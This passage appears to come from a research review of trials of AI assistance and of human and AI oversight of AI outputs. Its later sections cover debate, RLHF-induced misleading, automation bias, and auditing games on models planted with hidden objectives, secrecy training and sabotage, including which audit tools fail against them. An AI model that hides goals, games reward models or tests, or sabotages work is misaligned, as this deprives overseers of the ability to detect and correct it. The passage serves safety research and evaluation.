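Parallel work may be the hardest problem to fix. If a developer gives an agent a task and does something else for an hour, counting the whole hour makes AI look slow. Counting only the minutes spent on instructions and review makes it look fast, but ignores the time and attention lost in switching between jobs. The meaning of "time spent on a task" was fairly clear in the first trial, but is less clear now that agents work alone.

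*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a blog post by TFD (2026), uses METR's published data to explore how much selection might matter. The time saving was 6% overall, but 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour. This fits METR's suspicion that the missing tasks were the ones where AI helps most, although TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it made the difference larger. TFD estimates that the saving would be about 20% if half of the developers and tasks were missing and resembled the most favourable cases in the data. Selection could therefore have hidden an effect about three times as large as the measured one, but the calculation doesn't establish whether it did.

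METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to work without AI. Its pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave everyone eight hours to make the same machine learning script run faster and randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because the task is fixed, participants cannot leave out awkward tasks. But the result compares a newer model with an older one, so it doesn't show how much either improves on working without AI.

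### When benchmark scores did not predict what people could do

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested people who, unlike the programmers, mostly knew too little about the work to notice many of the AI's mistakes. In the summer of 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models, and gave them eight weeks to complete a series of practical tasks. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance, and the assessors did not know who had used AI.

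Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur about 76% of the time. The result surprised most subject experts and specialist forecasters. Benchmarks had suggested that AI would help a great deal. METR (2026) notes in a reflection on the trial that OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities.

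The trial leaves open whether AI helped, because only nine people finished. The confidence interval for the ratio of completion rates with and without AI runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have more than doubled the rate or cut it by three quarters. People with AI tended to get further before they stopped. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence from all the tasks and estimated a 1.4-fold improvement in success on a typical task. The range of plausible values was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may not have helped.

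Benchmark questions are usually well posed, but in the trial people had to work out what to ask, recognise a bad answer and act on a good one. Some made limited use of the tools, and 40% never uploaded an image, even though this might have helped the models diagnose a problem. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, while a 2026 model did better. The high benchmark scores therefore failed to predict the outcome both because people did not use the models as well as they could have and because the models did worse on real questions than on test questions.

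Opinions about AI also changed differently than in METR's trial. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, and people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. So using AI doesn't always make people overrate it. Novices who repeatedly fail at a practical task get clear feedback, while a programmer who finishes every task gets very little.

### Nine challenges in running such trials

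In mid-2025, Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 specialists, who had met similar problems in many fields. The specialists' studies were most often about biology and had a median of 110 participants. Paskov and colleagues grouped the problems into nine challenges and marked which kinds of validity each one threatens. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, so the list may leave out problems specific to trials inside such companies.

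Three of the nine threaten construct validity. The first is measurement, because researchers usually have to pick one way of doing a task to keep a study manageable, and finding no uplift there doesn't rule out uplift elsewhere. The second is the choice of a no-AI comparison, since some studies allow basic internet search while others provide human experts. The third is keeping the treatment constant. AI companies can change a model, its safety filters or its tools without notice, and one interviewee saw a model start refusing requests it had previously accepted. Paskov and colleagues consider this third threat the only one of the nine that is specific to language models, because a drug's formula doesn't change during a trial.

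If such a change reaches all participants at once, the comparison between groups may still be fair, but the study then measures the effect of a changing product. If it reaches only some participants, it also threatens internal validity.

Internal validity also suffers when people in the comparison group benefit from AI, through shared tips or secret use. One interviewee pointed out that patients in a drug trial usually can't get the drug on their own, whereas anyone can open a chatbot. The problem seems to have been small in these trials. Becker and colleagues found three cases of cheating in 54 screen recordings. In the biology trial, which blocked AI tools on the study's laptops, 4 of the 76 people assigned to work without AI admitted to using it occasionally.

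Differences in participants' skill with AI, and their expectations of it, also threaten internal and external validity. If more of the skilled users happen to be in one group, they distort the comparison, and if participants are less skilled than the people who will eventually use the tool, the result will not carry over. Researchers can hide from assessors which group each participant was in, as Hong and colleagues did, but participants always know whether they are using an AI system, and their expectations may change how hard they try.

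The remaining three challenges affect only external validity. Suitable participants may be impossible to recruit or too expensive, so one interviewee studied legal work with law students instead of practising lawyers. Companies often publish too few details of their studies, such as whether participants had a day or a week, for outsiders to know what the results apply to. Results also go out of date, because a trial, unlike a benchmark, needs new participants for each new model. The biology trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running.

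Paskov and colleagues leave out a fourth kind of validity because their interviewees' concerns were not mainly statistical. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* includes it as "statistical conclusion validity", meaning that the numbers are strong enough to support the claim. For new causal claims, the guidelines recommend a significance threshold of 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. METR's first trial would not meet that threshold, since its interval of +2% to +39% corresponds to a P value of roughly 0.03. A stricter reader would therefore treat the slowdown as suggestive. The evidence for a gap between belief and measurement is stronger, because even the favourable end of that interval is far from the 20% saving that the developers thought they had made.

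### From programmers to safety researchers

Existing trials related to AI safety do not test whether AI assistance improves the work of safety researchers. Several measure whether AI could help people do harm, including RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, which had 157 participants. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) tests AI assistance on safety-related rating tasks, but its participants are online crowd workers. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) involves 28 experienced safety researchers, but it compares their ideas with those of AI agents rather than comparing researchers with and without AI.

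The warning about self-reports carries over most easily to safety work. Chan and colleagues suggest asking staff at AI companies how much AI speeds them up, and comparing the answers from safety teams with those from other teams. But the developers in METR's trial misjudged AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points. The comparison could still be useful if both groups of teams were wrong by the same amount, but they do different work, and nobody has measured whether their errors match.

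The size of the effect carries over to safety work much less well. METR's developers were in a similar position to a safety engineer who maintains a large, familiar codebase, but not to a researcher who writes a short script for a new experiment. Becker and colleagues thought that AI might well substantially speed up small new projects even in early 2025. Alignment research includes both kinds of work, as well as reading, designing experiments and interpreting results, which METR's trials did not cover.

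Time was also a better measure for METR than it would be for alignment research. The projects had high standards, and another developer usually had to approve the code before it was added. The quality of the work was similar with and without AI, so the times are comparable. On fuzzy alignment tasks, a team could save time by doing worse work without anyone noticing. A trial would have to measure quality separately, which the biology trial could do only because its tasks had clear criteria for success.

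A trial of safety work would also need to be large. METR's first trial covered 246 tasks and about 490 hours of work, and its confidence interval was 37 percentage points wide. Halving that width would take roughly four times as many tasks. A single alignment project can easily take 490 hours and would provide only one result. Researchers could use shorter tasks, but they would then learn less about the long projects that safety depends on. Recruiting safety researchers willing to work without AI may also be harder now than recruiting such programmers was in 2025.

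AI may also change what researchers conclude, and even a trial that overcame these problems could miss this important effect. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, asked 50 specialists in causal analysis to study a dataset with an AI coding agent and recommend a policy. At four points in the analysis there were two defensible options, and a coin flip decided which one the agent would favour. The specialists did not know this, and they went with the agent's choice 86% of the time, when chance alone would give 50%. Asked afterwards to justify their decisions, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half said the final recommendation was more their own than the agent's.

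None of these choices was wrong, so measuring accuracy would not have detected the influence, and neither would measuring speed. In the trial, coin flips made the agent favour different options for different people. An ordinary agent would probably favour the same options for everyone, so the conclusions of safety researchers who all used it would be correlated.

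## Trials of AI help for people who check AI outputs

The specialists in Herdagdelen and colleagues' experiment mostly followed the AI agent, but every option it favoured was defensible. Following an AI does more damage when the AI is wrong. To find out how often people follow a wrong AI, researchers ask them to judge whether an AI's answer, code or argument is right, with or without AI help, in cases where the truth is already known. These trials measure whether people catch errors, while most trials of programmers measure how quickly they finish.

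### Early experiments, from 2024

OpenAI tested CriticGPT, a language model it had trained to point out errors in code written by ChatGPT. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) compares its critiques with those of contractors whose job was to rate ChatGPT's answers. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. Some programs contained subtle bugs that other contractors had inserted and described, so the right answer was known. The rest contained natural ChatGPT errors that an earlier rater had caught.

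CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. On the natural errors, contractors who didn't know the source of the critiques preferred CriticGPT's to a person's 63% of the time. But CriticGPT also reported more nonexistent bugs. Contractors who started from its draft wrote more complete critiques than contractors working alone, though no more complete than CriticGPT's own. They also reported fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT.

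McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on training data that one contractor had rated "flawless". Where it reported a problem, people who read its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Second contractors who rated "flawless" answers without a critique gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. This suggests that critics find errors people miss, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the 24% figure covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. Nobody had an independent record of which answers were faulty, so a persuasive but mistaken critique would also have raised the 24% figure.

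Debate is another way to help people check AI. Two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, and a less informed person decides between them. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read but the judges could not. They kept only questions on which all earlier readers, working without a time limit, had chosen the same answer. Human judges were right 60% of the time with no help and 88% of the time after a debate. With a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time, they were right 78% of the time. In tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, but more persuasive single advisers made them less accurate.

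However, software in this experiment marked which quotations came from the story, and the researchers told judges to trust only those. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without this tool, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story. The debaters differed from the judges only in what they had read, whereas a future model might also reason better than its judge.

Mistakes in checking also matter because models are trained to win approval, which worries Bowkis and colleagues. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns to produce outputs that score well with a stand-in for human raters. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared the outputs of small models before and after RLHF. People had three minutes to check an answer about a story they could consult, or ten minutes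 to check a program. Readers without a time limit established the correct answers about the stories, and full sets of software tests established whether the programs were correct.

After the model was trained, people approved of its outputs more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points in three set-ups, but the outputs were hardly more correct. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% and from 47% to 70% in the two story set-ups, and from 30% to 48% in programming. Some faulty programs passed all the simple tests that the evaluators wrote.

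Much of this effect may come from errors in the experiment. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code cut the stories so short that the model could not have worked out the answer to about 86% to 88% of the questions. The software that scored the answers did not receive the stories, so it could reward answers only for sounding plausible. When Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems in one story set-up and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human evaluation or re-run the programming set-up, and they accept that training for approval creates an incentive to mislead. Wen and colleagues' result is therefore best read as showing what can happen when neither the model nor its scorer can determine what is true. Some alignment research may take place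 under those conditions, but the result is weak evidence of how often ordinary training leads models to mislead people.

### Better than the person, or better than the AI

"AI helps people check" can mean that people do better with AI than alone, or that people and AI together do better than either alone. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with AI advice, but the AI alone was right 73% of the time. The AI therefore helped in the first sense but not the second. When the same researchers used photographs of birds, it helped in both senses, as people scored 81% alone, the AI scored 73% alone, and people with AI scored 90%.

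A company that must keep a human reviewer needs to know whether the reviewer does better with AI than without it. A company deciding whether to keep the reviewer needs to compare the AI alone with the AI and reviewer together. A reviewer who lowers accuracy in a trial may still be worth keeping, because the AI might be honest in the trial and sabotage the work later.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that statistically summarizes 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 and discusses the hotel and bird results. People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results.

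When people alone did better than the AI alone, the combination of the two beat both (0.46), but when the AI did better, the combination did worse than the AI (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI. Combining people with AI led to a loss on tasks that involved choosing between fixed options (−0.27), which is what most people who check outputs do. It led to a gain on tasks that involved creating content, but chance could explain that gain (0.19).

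Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeat the analysis for generative AI with 420 papers and find the same pattern. People working with AI showed a gain of 0.53 over people alone, but a loss of 0.35 against whichever was better, the person alone or the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some entries may be wrong. The effects also varied so much between experiments that the averages are a poor guide to any single use. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included a score for the AI alone, so most of them cannot show whether the person added anything.

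### Measuring automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice when it is wrong. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow incorrect advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. An auditor makes an error of commission by accepting a false report of a hidden goal, and an error of omission by no longer looking because the AI reported nothing.

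An overall accuracy score can hide automation bias, so researchers split the results by whether the AI was right. Let p be the share of cases in which it was. Let R₁ and R₀ be people's accuracy in those cases with and without AI help, and W₁ and W₀ their accuracy in the cases where the AI was wrong. Then:

uplift = p × (R₁ − R₀) + (1 − p) × (W₁ − W₀)

If W₁ is lower than W₀, the AI's mistakes are misleading people. The unaided score W₀ is needed because people would get some of these cases wrong even without the AI, so counting how often they agree with a mistaken AI overstates how much it misleads them.

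Suppose, with invented numbers, that people working alone are right 70% of the time, whether the AI is right or wrong. With AI help, they are right 90% of the time when the AI is right and 40% when it is wrong. In a trial where the AI is right in 90% of cases, the uplift is 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 30, or 15 percentage points. In a trial where it is right in only half, the uplift is −5 points, although people respond to the AI in the same way. In both trials, AI help raises the share of the AI's errors that people miss from 30% to 60%, which matters more than the uplift if their job is to catch those errors.

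The measured rate of harm from wrong advice also depends on the denominator. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), wrong AI advice led pathology experts to abandon 38 correct judgements in 560 assessments, or about 7%. The 560 include cases where the advice was right, so the rate among cases with wrong advice must be higher.

Automation bias may be weaker among experts doing their own work. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online crowd workers who had no stake in the tasks, while studies of experts at their usual tasks found weaker bias or none. Safety researchers might therefore resist bad advice better than the participants in many trials. But when researchers planted errors in an AI's assessments of teaching videos for *EduPanel* (2026),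 experts caught only 44% of them and objected to 10% of the correct assessments.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people two-option questions on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They told participants that the AI was usually but not always right. People answered each question alone, discussed it with GPT-3.5, and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the AI alone scored 75%.

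Each person had one question that the AI had originally got wrong. People answered 72 of these 192 questions correctly, or 38%, compared with about 82% of the questions that the AI had got right. The 38% overstates how well they did, because in 20 of the 72 cases the AI switched to the right answer during the conversation. Some participants first read AI-written arguments for both answers. This did not improve accuracy overall. It did improve accuracy on the questions the AI had got wrong, but Recchia and colleagues had not planned that analysis. In a second experiment, people who researched the AI's answers online became more confident in those answers, even when the answers were wrong.

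Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 experiment with more optimistic results, in which people with AI had beaten both people alone and the AI alone. On factual questions, people who had longer conversations with the AI did worse. One explanation is that the successful participants gave their own answer when they already knew it and otherwise accepted the AI's. That strategy works only as long as people know things that the AI does not.

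A Google DeepMind experiment had a better result, because it gave people only the cases the AI was unsure about. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked online workers to fact-check 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, and used the answers of more careful human raters as the correct ones. An AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time and individual workers 75.1%. The researchers ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed. They then gave people the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower. On these, a majority vote of the workers was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%, so using the workers' votes for these sentences raised accuracy on the full set from 87.7% to 89.3%.

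Jain and colleagues also tried nine kinds of AI help on the uncertain sentences. Only showing people search results and quoted evidence, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, raised accuracy significantly. With this help, workers were right 79.3% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 71.3% unaided. When the AI was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% unaided, a difference that chance could explain. Workers who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the AI was right, but they did worse than unaided workers when it was wrong, so overall they gained little or nothing. With the evidence-only help, people and AI combined reached 91.3% accuracy.

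| Accuracy (%) | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 |
| Bird photographs | 81 | 73 | 90 |
| Law, medicine and Lojban (Recchia and colleagues) | 55 | 75 | 71 |
| Fact-checking, with the work divided (Jain and colleagues) | 75 | 88 | 91 |

The division of work cut the AI's error rate from 12.3% to 8.7%. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences, which probably makes the result look slightly better than it is, though a range of other cut-offs also beat the AI alone. A bigger problem is that the published figures imply that about 125 of the roughly 167 remaining errors were in sentences no person would see, because the AI was confident about them.

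The AI's evidence also stopped helping once workers had practice. In a later round with the same pool of workers, unaided accuracy on the full set had risen to 82.7%, and showing people the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than no help at all. A single trial with beginners could therefore lead a company to adopt a tool that makes its experienced reviewers less accurate.

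Debate has helped less in these newer trials than it did with the science-fiction stories. Seeing two AI analyses that argued for opposite verdicts did not help Jain and colleagues' workers. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% among people who questioned a single AI adviser.

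The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but the debate group had started below the 50% expected from guessing. Judging from the percentages, that group had only about 90 people and the adviser group about 80, so the nine-point gap in their final scores could easily be due to chance. Combining several people's verdicts seemed to help more. When Carro and colleagues weighted votes by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

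The result most likely differs from Khan and colleagues' 88% because Khan and colleagues' judges could rely on verified quotations, while Carro and colleagues' judges had only the arguments. Experiments with AI judges support this explanation. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. If people are similar to these AI judges, giving reviewers a way to check arguments would help them more than giving them longer arguments.

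Checking gets harder when the output is a long series of actions by an AI agent, as it would be for an automated alignment researcher. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of people reviewing such work. People given a detailed record of the agent's steps missed small errors that had a large effect on the result. Displays that focused on the steps gave useful context but could also make people feel justified in trusting the agent too much.

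### When nobody knows the right answer

All these trials score people against a right answer, and the ways of getting one tend to exclude the hardest cases. Khan and colleagues kept only questions on which careful readers agreed. Jain and colleagues had people check single sentences because reliable verdicts on whole responses were harder to collect. Somebody had already caught the natural bugs used in the CriticGPT experiment. None of these tasks is fuzzy in Bowkis and colleagues' sense.

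The results probably carry over best when people fail for the same reason in both settings. Someone who accepts a confident but false claim about contract law because they lack the time or knowledge to check it may well do the same with a claim about an alignment experiment. The successes are harder to transfer because they depended on things that fuzzy tasks often lack. Verified quotations helped Khan and colleagues' judges, but there may be no text that settles whether a new model is scheming. Jain and colleagues could divide the work sensibly because they could confirm with labelled sentences that the AI's confidence matched its accuracy fairly well, which nobody can do without such labels.

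Trials with known answers are therefore better at ruling out a kind of AI help than at proving that it works. If people with an AI assistant miss most of its errors on questions with clear answers, there is little reason to expect them to do better on questions without clear answers. But a method that succeeds on known errors may fail on others. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that reads a model's internal signals. It was almost perfect at spotting flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but did little better than chance on flawed programs from the team's own RLHF-trained model.

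## Audits of models with planted flaws

Auditors of an ordinary AI model rarely find out what they missed, so researchers sometimes test them on a model with a planted flaw. A "red team" trains the model to behave badly in a particular way. Auditors then investigate it without knowing what the flaw is and report what they find. The red team knows the flaw, so it can check the report. Researchers call this an auditing game, and they call the altered model a "model organism", by analogy with the mice and flies that biologists study.

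In an auditing game, researchers can count the planted flaws that auditors miss and compare auditors who have a particular AI tool with those who don't. However, success on planted flaws may not carry over to flaws that arise in ordinary training, as the failure of Wen and colleagues' detector suggests.

### One hidden objective and four teams

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an auditing game that used a modified Claude 3.5 Haiku. Chatbots like Haiku are trained partly with a reward model, an AI that stands in for human raters in RLHF. The red team invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high marks to any recipe that contains chocolate. It trained Haiku on documents that presented these errors as real, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. Haiku also began to exploit errors among the remaining five. The 52 behaviours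 were connected only by the belief that reward models score them highly, so the researchers concluded that Haiku had learned a general objective of pleasing reward models. They also trained it never to admit that it had this objective.

Four teams then investigated the model, three of them with a representative sample of its training data. They chatted with it, asked it to rate its own character, and wrote parts of its replies to get it to reveal hidden information. Some used sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. After a period of open investigation, the red team showed each team one of the 52 behaviours and asked for its root cause and any other behaviours with the same cause. The three teams with training data answered correctly, but the fourth did not. The fastest team needed one researcher for 90 minutes.

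All three winning teams had found the few documents about reward-model errors, and could then read the list of errors there or ask the model for it. Anthropic warns that a real model's training data may contain no such explanation. With only four teams, it is also impossible to tell how much of the success came from the data and how much from the teams' skill.

The fastest team found the documents with a sparse autoencoder, but Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training data for text similar in meaning to the team's prompt worked just as well. The team's success was therefore weaker evidence than it first seemed that the autoencoder could read knowledge the model was concealing. The autoencoder was better than the search at explaining a particular answer. When the model put chocolate in an omelette, a search for similar text found only more recipes, while the autoencoder's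 active features included some about reward-model errors. How much the autoencoder helped depended on the question and on what other tools the auditors had.

### Auditors that can start again

Unlike a human team, an AI agent can repeat an audit without remembering the answer. Researchers can run the agent many times on the same model from the same starting state, with and without a tool, and compare its average success. This lets them estimate how the agent would have done without the tool, but not how a person would have.

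Later in 2025, Anthropic tested an investigator agent that could chat with the model, search the model's training data and use interpretability tools. The agent solved the reward-model game in 13% of runs, and it tended to stick with an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and had another agent pool their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

That increase is possible without any single investigation improving. If runs succeed independently 13% of the time, four of them have a 43% chance of including at least one right answer. Recognising the right answer among the wrong ones is harder, but in this game an agent could confirm a correct hypothesis fairly easily once it had reached the telltale documents. Anthropic had also developed the agent on the same game, so both figures may be somewhat inflated.

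Two other agents did narrower jobs. One wrote tests for a behaviour that researchers had specified, and its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs. The other held hundreds of conversations with a model to look for anything worrying, and found evidence of seven of ten planted behaviours. It produced many suspicious transcripts for a person to review, so that result also required the reviewer's time.

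### AuditBench

A tool may work on one model because of some peculiarity of that model. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 models for *AuditBench* by planting each of 14 behaviours in four different ways. Some behaviours, like constant flattery, appear in most conversations, while others appear only in certain contexts. For example, one model gives only praise to Anthropic researchers, and another subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy.

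The four ways combine two methods of planting a behaviour with two methods of hiding it. To plant it, the researchers trained a model either on chat transcripts that demonstrate the behaviour or on 40,000 documents that describe it. Sheshadri and colleagues report that at this stage the transcript-trained models confessed on about 9% of test prompts and the document-trained models on about 51%. The researchers then trained the models not to confess. The milder method used only examples of answers that don't confess. The stronger one also used confessions as examples of what to avoid, and it cut the confession rates to about 1% and 2% respectively.

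The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the audited model in all 13 configurations, and in 12 of them it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (word fragments), it had to submit ten guesses, and another AI model judged whether any of them matched the planted behaviour. The researchers ran each configuration 16 times on each audited model, for a total of nearly 12,000 audits.

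| Extra tool | Audits that found the behaviour (%) |
|---|---|
| None (chat only) | 35.5 |
| Text completion, with helper | 58.0 |
| User sampling, with helper | 53.2 |
| Prefilling, with helper | 51.6 |
| Any of these three without helper | 34.5–35.0 |
| Summaries from Petri | 30.9 |
| Honesty steering | 22.3 |

The three best tools get the model to write something other than a normal reply. In text completion, the model continues raw text. In user sampling, it writes the human's next message. In prefilling, it begins its answer with words the auditor chose. The "helper" is another AI model that writes many varied inputs, runs them all and gives the results to the agent. Without the helper, none of the three tools beat plain chat. Petri is an automated auditor that turns short scenarios into long test conversations, and honesty steering adjusts a model's internal activity to make it more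 candid.

The averages combine very different results for different models. Text completion with its helper found 86.6% of behaviours in document-trained models with the milder secrecy training. But in transcript-trained models with the stronger secrecy training, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve did worse. Tools that read or alter a model's internal activity raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group and lowered it slightly on models with the stronger secrecy training. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* similarly reports that a newer method, which isolates what training changed in a model, gave substantial gains on document-trained models and almost none on transcript-trained ones.

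Individual successes can also make a tool seem more useful than it is. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. Plain chat exposed this in 1 of 16 audits of a document-trained version, and a sparse autoencoder exposed it in 8. Text completion with its helper exposed it in 15 without access to the model's internals, so the sparse autoencoder's result is a less clear success for interpretability than the comparison with plain chat suggests.

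### The tool-to-agent gap

A quicker way to test an auditing tool is to run it on a model without an agent and have an AI judge check whether the output contains enough information to identify the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools with tests like this because full audits were too expensive to run for every design decision. They found that tools that produced good evidence in isolation often failed to improve the agent's results. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and trace it to three causes.

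The agents underused good tools. In two thirds of the audits that offered text completion without a helper, the agent never tried it. When agents had prefilling, they often started the model's reply with words it would probably have said anyway. The helpers worked largely because they took these decisions away from the agent.

Noisy tools also misled agents. Models under honesty steering often reported flaws they didn't have, and the agents spent effort investigating them. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as agents with plain chat, and half of them used those questions to follow up Petri's suggestions. Petri helped with some behaviours. Agents that had it detected a habit of deferring to mistaken users in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 for agents with plain chat. But they detected a concealed concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared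 with 60.

Agents sometimes had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but agents kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Another model grew increasingly peppy during a conversation. Petri's summaries described this, but agents mistook it for sycophancy. A judge who already knows the answer can easily connect such evidence to it, so testing a tool in isolation makes it look more useful than it is.

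A laboratory should therefore test a tool inside the process that will use it, with the same auditor, time limit and other tools. Even then, the result may not hold for a different auditor. Haiku 4.5 was already a small model when Sheshadri and colleagues used it, and a stronger agent might try text completion without being told to. Human auditors might ignore some of the noise that distracted Haiku, or be distracted by something else. AuditBench measures how much a tool helps an AI agent, which is only indirect evidence of how much it would help a person.

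An audit's summary can also leave out evidence that the auditing agent found. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran a light version of the audit that Anthropic carries out before it releases a model. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two benign versions. An auditing agent produced about 2,100 transcripts per model, along with scores and a summary. The summary and average scores exposed only one saboteur. The agent had flagged individual transcripts that incriminated the other two, but these did not stand out among thousands of others. A researcher who read the highest-scoring transcripts correctly identified all five models within two hours.

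The human reader was therefore essential. The game doesn't show how much the agent added, because nobody audited the models without it.

### False alarms

An auditor who reports a flaw in every model will flag all the flawed ones. AuditBench does little to guard against this, because all 56 models have a planted behaviour, the agent knows there is one to find, and nine wrong guesses don't lower the agent's score if the tenth is right.

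Treutlein and colleagues' game did include two benign models. The researcher put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model, so there were no false alarms. But an auditor who wrongly accused half of all benign models would still clear both of them a quarter of the time. The benign models also behaved worse than the versions of Claude that Anthropic releases, which made the game harder. If they had behaved as well as the released versions, the researcher could have identified all three saboteurs from the agent's scores alone.

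False alarms are a bigger problem for a tool with one of the best AuditBench scores. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used hundreds of models with planted behaviours to train a small add-on that makes a model describe what it has learned. An agent with this tool found 59% of AuditBench behaviours, compared with 53% for the next-best tool in their comparison. AuditBench's own figure for text completion with a helper is 58%, which would cut the lead to one percentage point. With the add-on, 33% of responses from two models trained to underperform on purpose described something of the kind, but so did 15.8% of responses from models with only other planted behaviours. On the original model, which had no planted behaviours, many of the reported behaviours were invented and resembled the add-on's training examples.

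The only large set of false-alarm figures for human auditors comes from flaws planted in research rather than in models. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) gave 25 AI-assisted auditors the full records of safety experiments, some of which a researcher had sabotaged. At one cut-off for suspicion, the auditors flagged 51% of the sabotaged records and 31% of the honest ones. Overall, they did not do significantly better than chance.

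This false-alarm rate would make the auditors' flags nearly useless where sabotage is rare. If 10 of 1,000 research records were sabotaged, auditors with these rates would flag about 5 of the 10 and about 307 of the other 990, so fewer than 2% of the flagged records would be sabotaged. About half the records in the study were sabotaged, which made the same auditors look much more useful.

### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

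The main objection to all these games is that a planted flaw may be easier to find than a natural one, or different in other ways. Sheshadri and colleagues raise this objection about their own models, which learned each behaviour through brief, narrow training. Such training changes a small and readable part of a model's internal activity. A flaw that developed gradually over all of training might be spread more widely through that activity.

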